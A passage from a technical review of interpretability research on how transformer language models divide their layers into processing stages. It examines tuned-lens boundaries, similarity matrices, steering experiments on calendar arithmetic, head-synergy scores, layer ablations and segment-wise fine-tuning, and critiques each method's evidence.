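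Varying $k$ leaves the procedure's other choices untested, because the smoothing, the cut at the midpoint and the training text stayed the same throughout. Smoothing over two layers blurs a 16-layer model four times as much, relative to its depth, as a 64-layer one, which could affect comparisons between small and large models.

The two families differed in how much of their extra depth went to the middle stage. Lombardo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the length of each stage against the number of layers. The slopes imply that every ten extra layers divide up like this:

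| Family | First stage | Middle stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| OLMo2 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.1 |

The paper describes the outer stages as roughly constant in length. That fits Qwen2.5 well, but in OLMo2 the outer stages take almost four of every ten extra layers, and the first stage's share of the extra layers is larger than its average share of the depth. Each line is fitted to only a few points, since there are only eight models in total.

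### Three stages or one smooth arch

Because the procedure returns two boundaries for any curve, the case for three stages depends on the curve's shape. If the first half were a straight slope, small random fluctuations would determine where the boundary fell.

To check that the curve rises, levels off and falls, Lombardo and colleagues fitted four families of curves to it. The generalised normal and its asymmetric version always have a single peak, while the Beta and Kumaraswamy families can take other shapes. The fits were good, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation the fitted curve accounts for) of at least 0.9 for most models and 0.75 at worst. The more flexible families fitted no better, which the researchers take to mean that the curves have no structure beyond a single peak.

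That comparison is weaker than it looks because none of the four families can fit a second plateau or a dip between two groups of layers. Beta and Kumaraswamy curves can be U-shaped or slope in one direction, but they cannot have two peaks in the middle of the model. At the lowest $R^2$, a quarter of the variation is unexplained, and it could be noise or extra structure.

A curve can also have a single peak without a plateau. Suppose the curve were a symmetrical parabolic arch with no special layers. The point on a parabola furthest from a chord is halfway between the chord's ends, so the rule would place boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth, giving stages of 25%, 50% and 25%. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* fixes these same boundaries in advance. The reported average stage sizes of about 20%, 59% and 21% differ from those of the parabola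 by less than the spread between models.

How the stages grow with model depth is better evidence than their average lengths. If the curve were an arch that stretched in deeper models, each outer stage would get a quarter of the extra layers. In Qwen2.5 the outer stages get far less, so something about the first and last few layers seems to stay at a fixed distance from the ends of the model. The OLMo2 result is less clear, because the first stage grows at almost exactly the rate expected from a stretched arch and only the last stage grows more slowly. Even the Qwen2.5 result is compatible with most middle layers doing similar work and only the layers near the input and output differing, which would still be a division into three parts but a less informative one.

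Other methods derive the number of regions from the curve. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) plots how strongly each layer separates contrasting examples of a concept, finds all the prominent peaks, and puts boundaries at the low points between them. Across 35 models, the curves often had several peaks, so it isn't safe to assume that layer curves in general have only one. This is consistent with the single peak in the lens curves, because the two methods measure different things. The number of peaks still depends on thresholds for how prominent a peak must be and when to merge two.

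### What the early predictions contain

Lombardo and colleagues named each stage after the work they think it does. In the first, "seeding multiplexing", layers write several candidate tokens into overlapping directions of the residual stream. In the second, "hoisting overriding", further updates raise one candidate above the others. In the third, "focal convergence", large updates, mainly from the MLPs, turn that candidate into a form the final readout can use.

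Some measurements do change near the boundaries. The effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of directions they use, rose through the first stage and levelled off near its end. In the last stage, the layers' updates grew by up to ten times, and in seven of the eight models they concentrated on fewer directions. These measurements are the best support for the two boundaries because they come directly from the activations, without the lens. Applying the chord rule to these curves too would show whether it returns the same layers.

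Prediction accuracy shows no such changes, and in all eight models it rose continuously, with no jump at either boundary. According to the abstract, the share of positions where the tuned lens ranked the eventual token first rose from 20% to 35% over the first stage, although a later passage gives 28–33% already at layer 1. It reached about 56% in the middle stage. The stages could still be real, since information could move to different directions while accuracy climbs steadily. But "seeding" and "hoisting" are claims about candidate tokens, and the accuracy curves alone would give no reason to put a boundary between them.

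The early candidates may also reflect little of the particular text. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues propose an account they call "Guess-then-Refine". They applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and sorted the top-ranked token at each layer by how common it is. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those common-token guesses had changed by the last layer.

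This gives a simpler explanation for much of the accuracy that Lombardo and colleagues found at layer 1. Some of it may come from frequent words that are easy to guess. A fixed guess can't account for all of it, because "the" makes up only 4–5% of the text that Gupta and colleagues counted, so a lens that always predicted "the" would be well below 20% accurate. Much of the rest might come from the current token, because some words often follow particular others. On this reading, the first layers have not yet assembled a set of candidates that suit the context.

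It is less clear whether these guesses come from the model or the lens. Because of its training objective, a tuned lens will predict overall word frequencies wherever the activations contain little information it can use. When Gupta and colleagues retrained a lens for Pythia 6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most common guess in early layers. They also found that the tuned lens's average probabilities matched those of the final layer, but this does not settle the question, since a lens that always predicted the average frequencies would match them too. Either way, the early layers seem to contain little context that the lens can use.

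Predictions also appear at very different depths for different tokens. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. For facts with three-token answers in Pythia, the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Lombardo and colleagues use one matrix per layer for all tokens, so a single pair of boundaries has to cover all these cases.

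Gupta and colleagues tested one computed boundary by intervening in the model, a step Lombardo and colleagues list as future work. On questions with a fixed set of answers, the lens showed the allowed answers rising to the top of the ranking first, and a choice between them only later. Gupta and colleagues defined the transition as the first layer where the allowed answers fill all the top places. These are the top four places for an exam question with options A to D, and the top two for a review to be labelled "positive" or "negative".

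They then copied the activation at the answer position from a review question into the same layer of a run on an exam question. The model still answered with one of the letters after a patch in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in a late layer. The depth at which the answers switched matched the computed transition in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the rule placed the transition too late because "neutral", which was not an allowed answer, and lowercase versions of the options stayed near the top of the ranking. The rule also requires a fixed list of answers, so it does not provide a general stage boundary.

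### Three stages in a similarity matrix

Agreement between independent methods would strengthen the case for three stages. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, report three as well: feature extraction, compression and specialisation. They studied GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and RoBERTa, an encoder that reads text in both directions and does not generate it. For each layer, they estimated the matrix $T_i$ that best maps its activations $H_i$ to those of the next layer, after subtracting the average activation from each:

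$$T_i = \tilde H_i^{\dagger}\,\tilde H_{i+1}$$

The symbol $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution. The researchers then counted the singular values of $T_i$ above a threshold and called this count the effective rank. A low effective rank means that the layer maps its input onto fewer directions.

In GPT-2, the effective rank was 683, 740 and 728 in layers 0, 1 and 2, fell to 323 in layer 3, and then rose gradually to 756 in layer 11, the last layer. The sudden drop is a natural place for a first boundary, but the rise has no comparable jump to mark a second. Applied to layers 3 to 11, the chord rule would still place a boundary at layer 7, although the effective rank shows no distinct change there.

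Fu and colleagues base the three stages mainly on a matrix of similarities between all pairs of layers, computed with centred kernel alignment. They write that the matrix enables "automatic identification" of the stages, but they give no algorithm or threshold for finding the boundaries and appear to have read them from the plots. They also give different extents for the middle stage. In one passage they put the compression bottleneck at layers 3–6, without naming the model, and in another they match the compression stage to layers 3–10 of GPT-2. The more specific labels in their GPT-2 results, such as "syntax analysis" for layers 3 and 4, come from earlier work on other models, not from their own measurements.

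RoBERTa did not show the compression, and the DeepSeek model showed it only mildly. The compression also depends on the method. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a technique that captures nonlinear relationships, the effective rank stayed high throughout and the compression in the middle layers disappeared. The effective rank of GPT-2's layer 3 also ranged from 64 to 507 depending on the threshold they used, although even 507 is well below the first two layers' effective rank of about 763.

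The two papers report the same number of stages but characterize the middle one differently. Fu and colleagues describe middle layers as compressing their input into fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues found that, in all eight models, the updates layers write to the residual stream spread over the most directions in the middle stage. Because the measurements differ, both results could be right, but neither confirms the other's account of what the middle layers do.

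*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a way to compute boundaries from a similarity matrix. The method is for image models but would work on any such matrix. It divides the layers into a chosen number of contiguous blocks, scores each block by the average similarity among its layers, and finds the division with the highest total score. It doesn't have to try every division, because the best way to split the first 20 layers into three blocks can be built from the best ways to split shorter runs into two. Two teams with the same matrix and the same number of blocks would get the same boundaries.

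The number of blocks is an input, however, so a search for three would return three even if similarity faded steadily with the distance between layers. To test whether three is the right number, researchers could run the same search on an artificial matrix with that steady fade and no blocks, and check whether the real model's matrix scores clearly higher. They would have to repeat this for two, four and five blocks, since the real matrix might score higher by a similar margin each time if no number of stages fits the model best.

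## Locating a stage boundary by steering inputs and answers

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, locate the boundary by intervening on the model. At every layer, they steer either a word in the prompt or the answer the model is about to give, and they put the boundary where steering the answer starts to have a larger effect than steering the prompt word. A boundary computed from lens weights or layer similarities would still have to be tested with an intervention. They use Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 0.3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which come from different families but are close in size.

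### Two ways to turn March into April

The main experiment uses a task from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Every prompt has the form "Let's do some calendar math. [interval] months from [month] is". The 12 intervals and 12 starting months give 144 prompts. Haim and McNamee look only at the model's scores, or logits, for the 12 month names and take the month with the highest score as its answer. Llama gets 95% of the prompts right, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

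The correct answer to "Two months from January is" is March. Input-centred steering tries to change it by acting on the token "January". To push that token towards "February" at layer $\ell$, the researchers average the residual stream over every occurrence of "February" in the prompts and subtract the same average for "January":

$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{February}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{January}}$$

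Each bar shows an average. The vector is added to "January" at layer $\ell$, and the remaining layers run as usual. If those layers still depend on that token, the model's preference should move from March towards April.

Answer-centred steering acts on the last token, "is", from which the model produces its answer. The formula is the same, but the researchers group the prompts by the model's answer. They take the average last-token vector for prompts answered "April" and subtract the average for those answered "March". Because the groups include wrong answers, the vector reflects what the model will output rather than the correct answer.

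For both kinds of steering, the measured effect is the change in the model's preference between the old answer $\gamma$ and the new one $\gamma'$:

$$C = \Delta_{\text{after}} - \Delta_{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta = \text{logit}(\gamma') - \text{logit}(\gamma)$$

Suppose the logits for March and April are 14 and 11 before steering and 12 and 13 afterwards. Then $C$ is $1 - (-3) = 4$, and the model now answers April. If April's logit had risen to 13 while March's stayed at 14, $C$ would be 2, but the model would still answer March. A positive $C$ therefore means that steering moved the logits in the intended direction, but not necessarily enough to change the answer.

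The researchers steer the month, the interval and the answer of each prompt towards each of the 11 alternatives, which takes 4,752 steered predictions per layer. Finding the boundary requires repeating this at every layer, but each prompt is short and needs only one predicted token.

### Where the curves cross

Steering the starting month had a larger effect than steering the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and a smaller effect in roughly the last third. Since the starting month and the answer are both months, steering the starting month might have pushed the answer directly. Haim and McNamee therefore also steered the interval, for example from "Two" to "Three", and again found an effect in the early part of the model. The same pattern appeared in two other tasks, Days (days of the week) and Clock Math (times of day).

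The boundary is set at the intermediate layer where the interval curve and the answer curve are closest, and it was consistent across the three tasks. A second method, lightly smoothing the curves and looking for a zero crossing, gave boundaries that agreed across tasks to within 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer in a 32-layer model.

Both rules are explicit, so another team could repeat them without interpreting a plot. But the crossing depends on the height of each curve. Doubling the length of the answer vectors would probably raise the answer curve and move the crossing earlier, even if both kinds of steering still started and stopped working at the same layers. Haim and McNamee add each vector at its natural size, which is a reasonable convention but not the only one.

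A boundary about two-thirds of the way through doesn't match either of the boundaries that Lombardo and colleagues computed from tuned lenses, which averaged about 20% and 79% of the depth. The results don't contradict each other, because the models were mostly different and individual models varied a lot around those averages, but the steering result doesn't confirm the three stages either.

### Abrupt steering effects and gradual geometry

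Haim and McNamee describe the change in steering as sharp, but they found that the geometry of the residual stream changes more gradually. They studied this geometry using sets of 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, either 15 or 500–600 tokens long. Every sequence ended in a full stop, so they could compare the same token in different contexts (the final full stop) with different tokens in different contexts (the fourth token from the end). They also shuffled the words of each sequence to see which patterns depended on coherent text.

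One measurement was the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. For the full stops, it rose and fell in the early layers and then settled. For the varied tokens, it followed a broader curve, often with several peaks. Untrained models gave different profiles, so training seems to produce these patterns. But the patterns don't indicate any one boundary.

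The other measurement concerned predictions. For each pair of sequences, the researchers compared the distance between two residual-stream vectors with the difference between the model's next-token predictions, measured by a symmetric version of the KL divergence. They used both the angle between the vectors and the ordinary straight-line distance, which also depends on their lengths, or norms:

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\cos\theta$$

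If two vectors point the same way but have lengths 1 and 3, the angle between them is zero and the distance is 2. For the full stops, both angle and distance tracked the difference in predictions more closely with depth. For the varied tokens, angles were unrelated to predictions in the early layers and became clearly related to them after the steering boundary, but straight-line distance never showed a stable relationship. The researchers conclude that late layers encode the prediction mainly in the vector's direction, while its length carries other information.

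They tested this by steering direction and length separately. Giving a token the target group's average direction while keeping its original length worked for answers in the late layers. Changing only the length had little or no effect at any layer.

Much of the result about length follows from the architecture. These models normalise the residual stream before the final readout, so the two vectors in the example would give nearly the same prediction at the last layer. Each layer also normalises its own input, so lengthening a vector mostly makes later updates smaller relative to it. The more informative finding is how early the angles begin to track predictions.

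Changing only the direction of an input token's vector had little effect, even in early layers where ordinary input steering worked. Haim and McNamee take this to mean that early angles do not control the prediction. That is hard to reconcile with the normalisation, which leaves a layer with little information about its input besides direction. Replacing the whole vector for "January" with one from a prompt about February would be a useful check, since the two vectors should have similar lengths.

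Differences in the data may also partly explain why the causal change is sharp and the geometric change is gradual. The steering curves average over prompts that differ in only two words, so the relevant computation could easily happen at the same depth in all of them. The geometric curves average over varied Wikipedia sentences, which could hide abrupt changes, as could the averages that Lad and colleagues used. Measuring the geometry on the Months prompts would make the comparison fair.

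*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing this for Llama 3.1 8B, with differently worded questions about months, weekdays and hours. Earlier work had shown that models arrange months and weekdays in a circle. Interventions showed that the answer was available at the last token from about layer 18, counting from zero, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find such a circle for the answer there until layers 22–25. So the geometry seems to lag behind the causal change in at least one case where the prompts were the same.

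### Copying information to the last token

Input-centred steering acts at the token "January" or "Two", while answer-centred steering acts at "is". Once attention has copied the relevant information from "January" to the last token, steering at "January" can no longer affect the answer. The crossover may therefore mark the end of this copying rather than a change in the kind of computation. Engels and colleagues had already noted that models in earlier studies of arithmetic copied the relevant information to the token before the result and did the calculation there.

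A similar handover occurs outside arithmetic. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters for the capital of Italy and replaced the activation for "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. When they did this below the top third of the layers, the models answered "Paris". In the top third, the replacement had no effect and the models answered "Rome". Ben-Artzy and Schwartz concluded that the model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally. Input steering stops working here at about the same depth as in the Months task, and a change in where the information is located is enough to explain this.

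However, copying alone would not make answer-centred steering work. In the Months task, each correct answer belongs to 12 prompts, in which each starting month and each interval appears once. If the last token held only separate copies of the two inputs, both would largely average out, and the groups for "March" and "April" would have nearly the same mean, leaving almost no difference to steer with. In a model that answers accurately, the rise of the answer curve therefore suggests that the last token has begun to combine the inputs. This argument is weaker for Qwen, because its wrong answers unbalance the groups.

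Feucht and colleagues separated the two events in Llama. They copied the whole last-token activation at layer 15 from one weekday question into another, and this transferred the interval 81% of the time. Patching the starting day at its own position stopped working after about layer 17. The answer appeared at the last token at about layer 18, a relative depth of 0.56. That is somewhat earlier than two-thirds of the way through the model, but the wording and the interventions differ.

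They also compared both kinds of information at the same position, which Haim and McNamee's design does not do. At each layer, they used a trained search to look for a small set of directions in the last token's vector that would transfer only the starting month, only the interval or only the answer from one prompt to another. Just before the layer-18 MLP, swapping the starting month worked almost every time. After that MLP, its success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer worked instead. This abrupt reversal at a single position is good evidence that the content changes as well as its location, even though a trained search can find directions that the model does not normally use.

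The content after layer 18 still needs processing to become a prediction. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", the month that 14 wraps round to. The model seems to add the numbers first and convert the sum to a month in later layers. Haim and McNamee call the computation after the boundary "prediction-forming", but the name is loose because part of that computation still processes the question.

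None of the controls in Haim and McNamee's experiments removes the difference in position. Steering the interval rules out a direct link between two month names, but the interval is also an input token at an earlier position. The Days and Clock Math tasks have the same structure. The geometric analysis does compare layers at a fixed position, and the angles begin to track predictions at about the right depth, but that would also happen if the last token lacked the context to make the prediction until attention supplied it.

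The most useful missing control would block the last token's attention to earlier tokens after a chosen layer. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) did this for sums of three numbers in Llama 3 8B. They replaced each token's activation after the first 15 layers with its average over similar prompts containing the same token, which removed information about the other numbers. The last token could then attend to the other positions only in layers 15 and 16, and in later layers only to itself and the start-of-text marker. With these restrictions, the model still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. In the intact model, blocking the last token's attention at layer 15 alone caused a large drop in performance on every arithmetic task tested.

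Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a result that seems to conflict with this when they skipped all attention from a chosen layer onwards. On simple sums, a model trained for mathematics fell to chance whichever layer they started from. But skipping attention also removes the last token's access to the start marker, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that losing this access alone severely damaged performance. A control for the Months task should therefore leave that access in place. If steering the starting month stops affecting the answer at the same layer where blocking attention becomes harmless, the end of input steering marks the handover.

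The handover took longer in Pythia and GPT-J, where Mamidanna and colleagues needed seven or eight layers of transfer and the stripped-down models kept only 44–79% of the full models' correct answers. Even in Llama 3 8B, the arrangement that worked for bare sums kept at most 2% of correct answers when the same calculations appeared in a short word problem or a line of Python code. The Months, Days and Clock Math prompts are much closer to bare sums. Each has a fixed template and a small set of possible answers, and the researchers score only those answers, so they would not detect steering that made the model output something else.

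Haim and McNamee suggest that language models generally turn context into a prediction this way, but they list testing only one class of tasks as a limitation. Word problems would be a good next test, because information may need to move from the prompt to the last token over many more layers. The two steering curves might then overlap for much of the model's depth, and the layer where they cross would not reliably show where either intervention works. Testing models well above 8 billion parameters would show whether the boundary stays at two-thirds of the depth or at a roughly fixed number of layers from the first or last layer.

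## Finding the layers that carry out reasoning

The calendar experiments located the point where a model determines a single short answer. A maths word problem takes many such steps, spread over dozens or hundreds of generated tokens, and it is less obvious that the same layers do the reasoning in every step. In *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that the middle layers do. They call these layers the middle computation stage in the current version of the paper, titled *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. A different team wrote the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. Layer numbers below count from zero.

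### Scoring attention heads by synergy

The criterion comes from information theory. When two sources carry information about a target, some of it is redundant (either source supplies it), some is unique to one source, and some is synergistic, which means that it appears only when both sources are read together:

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Suppose two coins are tossed and the target is whether they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it, so the one bit of information is all synergy. If the sources and the target are all copies of one toss, the bit is all redundancy. Mutual information gives only three equations for the four quantities, so the method has to define one of them. Zhang and colleagues define redundancy as the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$.

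They apply this to pairs of attention heads while a model answers questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. At each generated token they record one number per head, the length of its output vector at the position that predicts the next token. For every pair of heads, they then measure how well the two numbers at one token predict the two numbers at the next. The full decomposition has 16 terms, and they keep two. The composition score $S_{\text{comp}}$ is synergy that is still synergy at the next token, and the preservation score $S_{\text{pres}}$ is redundancy that is still redundancy. A head's final score averages the difference over all the other heads:

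$$S(h_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left[S_{\text{comp}}(h_i,h_j) - S_{\text{pres}}(h_i,h_j)\right]$$

In Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, the high-scoring heads cluster in layers 11–23. Layers 0–10 and 24–34 contain mostly preservation heads. Another team could reproduce the scores from the published settings, but the layer boundaries come from a heat map, and no rule defines where the middle stage begins.

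This score is only loosely linked to reasoning. Its time steps run from token to token, so it can't show that a layer combined features from the layer below. It also reduces each head's output to its length, which discards the output's content. And its definition of redundancy gives odd results in simple cases. If the target records the results of two independent coin flips, each flip supplies one bit that the other lacks, but the definition counts one bit as redundant and one as synergistic.

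Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on four other models. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the composition heads lay in the early-to-middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B they alternated with preservation heads, and in Gemma 3 12B the pattern was broad and noisy. The researchers argue that these results fit their account because the composition heads lie away from the outermost layers and the stage need not be contiguous or centred. That makes the claim very easy to satisfy. The Llama result is evidence against a stage defined as a contiguous run of layers.

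### One rule in two vocabularies

A better test of abstraction is whether a layer represents a rule the same way when the words change. The researchers wrote sequences that follow simple patterns of repetition, using two vocabularies with no words in common. The pattern ABBA becomes "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. If a layer arranges both sets of sequences similarly, shared words cannot explain the similarity.

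The first comparison of the two arrangements used centred kernel alignment, with 50 sequences per pattern in each vocabulary. Some of the six patterns had three words and some had four, so a layer that encoded only length would also score above zero.

Their probes avoid this problem by using six four-word patterns: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. Each prompt gives two complete examples and the first three words of another. The researchers used a linear classifier to predict the pattern from what a single layer adds to the residual stream, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$. They trained it on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, then swapped the vocabularies and averaged the results. As a control, they trained a second probe to identify the last visible word.

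In the middle layers, the two vocabularies aligned more closely and the pattern was easier to read, while the word probe did not follow the same curve. This is decent evidence that these layers represent something more general than the words. However, the pattern probe should be judged against 50%, not the 17% expected from guessing among six patterns, because the three visible words of the unfinished example narrow the choice to two even without the complete examples. The task also involves only noticing which words repeat, so a layer could represent the pattern well and contribute nothing to solving a maths problem.

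### Skipping layers and removing heads

To find out whether later computation depends on the middle layers, Zhang and colleagues used three main interventions:

- Whole-generation ablation skips a layer while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the answer.
- Prompt-only ablation skips the layer while the model reads the prompt, then restores it.
- Direct subtraction removes what layer $s$ wrote from the input of one later layer $\ell$ and reruns only layer $\ell$. A variant counts the effect only at later token positions.

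In each case they measured how much the later layer's own contribution $C_\ell$ changed:

$$D(s,\ell) = \frac{\lVert C_\ell - \tilde C_\ell^{(s)}\rVert}{\lVert C_\ell\rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means the change was half the length of the original contribution. Across the five models, interventions on interior layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. The prompt-only results are the most informative, because an effect that persists after the layer is restored must come from information the layer left in the prompt's activations.

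But $D$ measures changes in activations, and even a large change can leave the answer the same. Lad and colleagues measured how deleting layers affected the final prediction and found nearly the opposite pattern, in which the first layer was essential and deleting middle layers had much less effect. $D$ also depends on a layer's position, because a late layer has few layers after it to affect, and on the length of the subtracted vector, because subtracting a longer vector will usually change a later layer's activations more. Subtracting random vectors of matching length would show how much of the effect depends on the vectors' content.

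The head-removal experiment does measure accuracy, using GSM8K. The researchers removed heads cumulatively in three orders (highest composition score first, highest preservation score first, and random) and tested the model as heads were removed. In all five models, accuracy fell faster when composition heads were removed first than when preservation heads were, and it typically fell faster than with random removal. The paper's text describes the order of the curves but doesn't give the drops in percentage points. An earlier version mentions a "performance crash of up to 400 percent", which cannot refer to accuracy because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%.

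So the score seems to find heads that matter. It is less clear whether the score works better than choosing heads from the middle of the model, because the random heads came from every layer except the first and last. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the composition heads would test whether the score helps beyond picking the right layers.

### The same model under different tests

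Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time and found that which layers matter depends on the task and how it is scored. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When they scored the models by the probability assigned to each option, only the earliest layers were critical. When the models had to write out answers to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage.

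In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy on a key-value retrieval task by up to 80 percentage points, while removing later layers had little effect. Commonsense questions also depended mostly on early layers. On GSM8K, removing certain middle or deep layers greatly reduced accuracy, by more than 50 points in the worst case for Qwen3-8B.

This comparison varies the scoring method as well as the task, because Song and colleagues scored retrieval by probability and GSM8K by generated answers. Small errors accumulate in long answers. If a damaged model gets each token right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, only about 37% of 100-token answers are correct. MathQA, a maths benchmark that they scored by probability, lost at most 8 points from any removal, although the effects did reach into the middle layers. Reasoning may therefore appear to depend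 on deep layers partly because long answers depend on every layer. Asking the model to copy out a long passage would help separate the effects of length and reasoning, since copying takes many tokens but little reasoning.

The GSM8K results also fit poorly with a single middle stage of reasoning. Layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most damaging to remove from Qwen3-8B. In the closely related base model, Zhang and colleagues put layer 6 in the early region and layer 23 at the end of the middle region. Layer 35 is the last layer, and removing certain single heads there lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most others had little effect. Zhang and colleagues excluded the last layer from their head-removal experiment, so they could not have found these heads.

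Training can also change how much reasoning depends on each layer. Song and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. In both versions, GSM8K accuracy depended most on shallow and middle layers, which is in tension with the paper's summary that reasoning relies on deeper ones. The retrained version was slightly more robust in its deep layers. Restoring the original attention output weights in the retrained version, one layer at a time, lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers and changed it little in later ones.

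### Segmenting a model with translated questions

If the important layers vary by model and task, a practical method should identify them for each model and task. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) propose such a method in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* and use it to choose which layers to train. They divide a model into conceptualization layers, which turn language into abstract representations; reasoning layers, which they split into "active" and "idle" ones; and textualization layers, which turn the result back into language.

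The researchers studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and three logic datasets: ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogicalDeduction. GPT-4 translated the questions from English into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. At each layer $k$, they computed the average cosine similarity $g^k$ between the last-token vectors for the same question in two languages. The similarity rose in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell near the end.

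The first boundary is the layer where this curve stops accelerating. The algorithm compares the rise after each layer with the rise before it:

$$c_k = (g^{k+1} - g^k) - (g^k - g^{k-1})$$

This difference is the curve's second derivative, and the boundary is the first layer where its sign changes. For Llama-3 on ProofWriter in English and Chinese, the first four similarities are 0.582, 0.640, 0.745 and 0.772. The second derivative is 0.047 at layer 1 and −0.078 at layer 2, so the boundary is layer 2.

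For the other boundaries, the algorithm compares each layer's vector with that of the next layer. It labels a run of layers idle if this similarity exceeds 0.94. The layers between the first boundary and the idle run are the active reasoning layers, and those after the idle run are textualization layers. The results were:

| Model | Task | Conceptualization | Active reasoning | Idle reasoning | Textualization |
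|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | ProofWriter, FOLIO | 0–1 | 2–19 | 20–29 | 30–31 |
| Llama-3 | LogicalDeduction, GSM8K | 0–1 | 2–21 | 22–29 | 30–31 |
| Qwen2 | ProofWriter, FOLIO, GSM8K | 0–2 | 3–25 | none | 26–27 |
| Qwen2 | LogicalDeduction | 0–2 | 3–23 | 24–25 | 26–27 |

This method is better than reading a heat map because its rules are explicit, but the rules are also fragile. Detecting a sign change takes two consecutive second derivatives, so the earliest boundary the algorithm can return is layer 2. In the ProofWriter example, similarity kept rising to 0.851 at layer 12, and the second derivative changed sign again at layer 4. Shao and colleagues report that nearly all tasks and languages gave layer 2 for Llama-3. That consistency means less because the algorithm cannot return an earlier layer. In the three Qwen2 cases with no idle layers, the stated rules don't determine where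 textualization starts.

The word "idle" is also doubtful, because a layer can write a sizeable update and still leave the vectors before and after it very similar. In the same ProofWriter example, similarity between the English and Chinese versions fell from 0.813 at layer 23 to 0.629 at layer 29, all within the "idle" layers. Such a drop is the paper's own sign of textualization.

High similarity between a layer's representations of different languages also doesn't show that the layer reasons. A model that understood a question but didn't reason about it could produce the same plateau in similarity. Evidence that these layers carry out reasoning has to come from interventions.

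### What fine-tuning by segment gained

To choose which segment to train, the researchers reduced the numerical precision of one segment's weights to four bits and measured accuracy. Then they kept that segment at 16 bits, reduced the rest to four, and measured accuracy again. They chose the segment with the largest difference between the two accuracies. This method selected the active reasoning layers in every case except Llama-3 on GSM8K, where it selected layers 0 and 1.

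That exception is based on a small margin. The difference was 3.1 points for layers 0–1 and 2.0 for the active layers, and the accuracies had standard deviations of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points. Reducing the precision of the active layers did slightly more damage. Elsewhere, the active segment had an advantage because it contained more than half of the model's layers.

Training used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a layer and leaves its original weights alone. The comparisons were LoRA on every layer and AdaLoRA, which spreads a limited number of trainable parameters across the whole model and shifts them towards the more important weights. The researchers gave AdaLoRA the same parameter budget as the selected segment. Accuracies, in per cent, are averages over four runs:

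| Model and task | Untrained | All layers | AdaLoRA | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ProofWriter | 45.7 | 56.1 | 47.8 | **57.7** |
| Llama-3, FOLIO | 55.4 | 52.1 | 57.1 | **58.2** |
| Llama-3, LogicalDeduction | 46.3 | 53.3 | 49.4 | **53.6** |
| Llama-3, GSM8K | 50.0 | 67.8 | 72.4 | **74.0** |
| Qwen2, ProofWriter | 48.0 | 53.2 | 48.3 | **53.5** |
| Qwen2, FOLIO | 34.3 | **45.0** | 18.0 | 44.7 |
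| Qwen2, LogicalDeduction | 50.3 | 53.8 | 51.4 | **57.1** |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | **78.9** | 74.5 | 77.5 | 75.8 |

Training only the selected layers beat training all layers in seven of the eight cases, scored 2.3 points higher on average across all eight, and took 11.4% less time. Only three of the gains clearly exceed the variation between runs. Two are for Llama-3, on FOLIO and GSM8K, and the third is a small gain for Qwen2 on GSM8K, where every kind of training left the model worse than before. For Qwen2, the selected segment was 21 or 23 of the 28 layers, so the method came close to training the whole model.

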